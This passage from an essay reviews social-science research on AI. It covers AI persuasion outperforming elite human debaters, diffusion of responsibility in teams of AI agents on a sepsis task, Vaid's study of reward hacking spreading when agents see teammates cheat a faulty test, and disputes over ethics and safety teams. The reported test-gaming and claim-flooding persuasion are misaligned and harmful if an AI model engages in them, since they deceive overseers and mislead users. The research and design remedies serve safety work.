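The researchers compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. One group included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid for time to prepare and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat the tournament winners by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect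 as large as the AI average.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made little difference. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When it had to write at about the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

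The most likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

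When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, and people may be better at persuading those who already know and trust them.

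This is unusually strong social science, and engineers could act on it. A developer worried about persuasion could limit how much a model writes, and how fast, when it argues about politics. That would make the chatbot less appealing, since people also want long, quick, informative answers. There is no sign so far that any developer has changed a model or postponed a release because of the study. The clearest decision connected with it was to withhold most of the transcripts under the institute's policy, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive systems.

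The finding should also interest anyone designing AI debates. Barnes and colleagues limited an argument to 250 characters, and Carro and colleagues asked their debaters to stay under 100 words a turn. If people give too much credit to the number of claims, these limits may matter more than their designers realized.

### When the subjects are AI agents

Two studies from November 2026 used ideas from social science without studying people. Companies increasingly run teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. These teams can go wrong in ways similar to how human teams do.

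Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, borrowed the concept of diffusion of responsibility from psychology. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had shown that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others could. Srinivasan and colleagues asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

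A single agent tended to favor catching sepsis, but a team with one manager and eight programmers often did not. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and small for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Testing a model alone, or on one team task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on a different task.

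The agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger they saw, because it was outside their assigned part. Group chats, reviews of each other's work, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help. It worked much better to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, which is roughly what someone who studies the bystander effect would have advised.

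Srinivasan and colleagues have better evidence for the remedies than for the explanation, because they assigned the remedies experimentally. To test the explanation, they used another AI model to record from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Those records accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task. But the model had each run's outcome before it read the transcripts, which could have biased its findings even though it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation also had weaker support in the news task, and all the agents were Claude models.

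*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) builds on research showing that people conform to what they see others do, especially when the group approves. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules required them to report the problem and forbade them to write code just to pass the test. Seven percent of agents broke this rule when working alone, compared with 94 percent when they worked in a team and could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

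Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but when it came afterward, 82 percent cheated anyway.

Those figures come from one OpenAI model, which supplied most of the 20,111 agents. Other OpenAI models followed the same pattern to different degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem and did not occur on the next.

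It's also doubtful how much of this is social. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 84 cases out of 84 when it was shown as a teammate's work, and in 72 when it was shown as their own earlier attempt. Among agents working alone, cheating rose from 4 cases in 68 to 30 when a single sentence told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The agents seem to have responded mainly to permission and to having a working example, and less to the fact that a teammate had cheated. Vaid considers both permission and the working example as explanations.

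This doubt doesn't undermine the practical advice. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This and the safety lead are specific design choices, so they are easier to adopt than most of what fieldworkers once offered designers. Two of the team study's researchers work at Anthropic, so its findings can easily reach the company. Both studies are only weeks old, and neither reports that a company has adopted its advice.

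### Ethics teams and independence

Before alignment teams grew, technology companies had hired people to work on AI ethics. Some were social scientists, and social scientists also studied this group. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed such people in Silicon Valley and found that they tended to work within the industry's assumptions that talented engineers can be trusted to work out what is right, that technology can fix ethical problems, and that the market limits what a company can do. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) report that practitioners said their companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as bad press.

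*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) describes the obstacles more concretely. Companies organized their work around product launches, which ethics work could delay. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk. User researchers are in a similar position, but ethics specialists are less likely to find a design change that earns the company millions of dollars.

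Several of these teams did not last. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on the 2021 study, led a team at Twitter that examined the harms of Twitter's algorithms. The company cut the team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. It kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI, but lost the people whose job was to help product designers apply those rules.

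Researchers who measure AI's effects can also come into conflict with their employers. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded internally that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. The two statements are compatible, because a company can sincerely want useful research and still be reluctant to publish a study that shows its product putting people out of work. Meta's researchers met a similar reluctance.

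The most serious recent dispute involved safety researchers, not social scientists. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

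The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for good motives. But an outside evaluator is one of the few people a researcher can tell about a finding that managers would prefer to ignore. Unless the rules make clear what employees may tell evaluators, cautious employees will say less, whether they study models or the people who use them.
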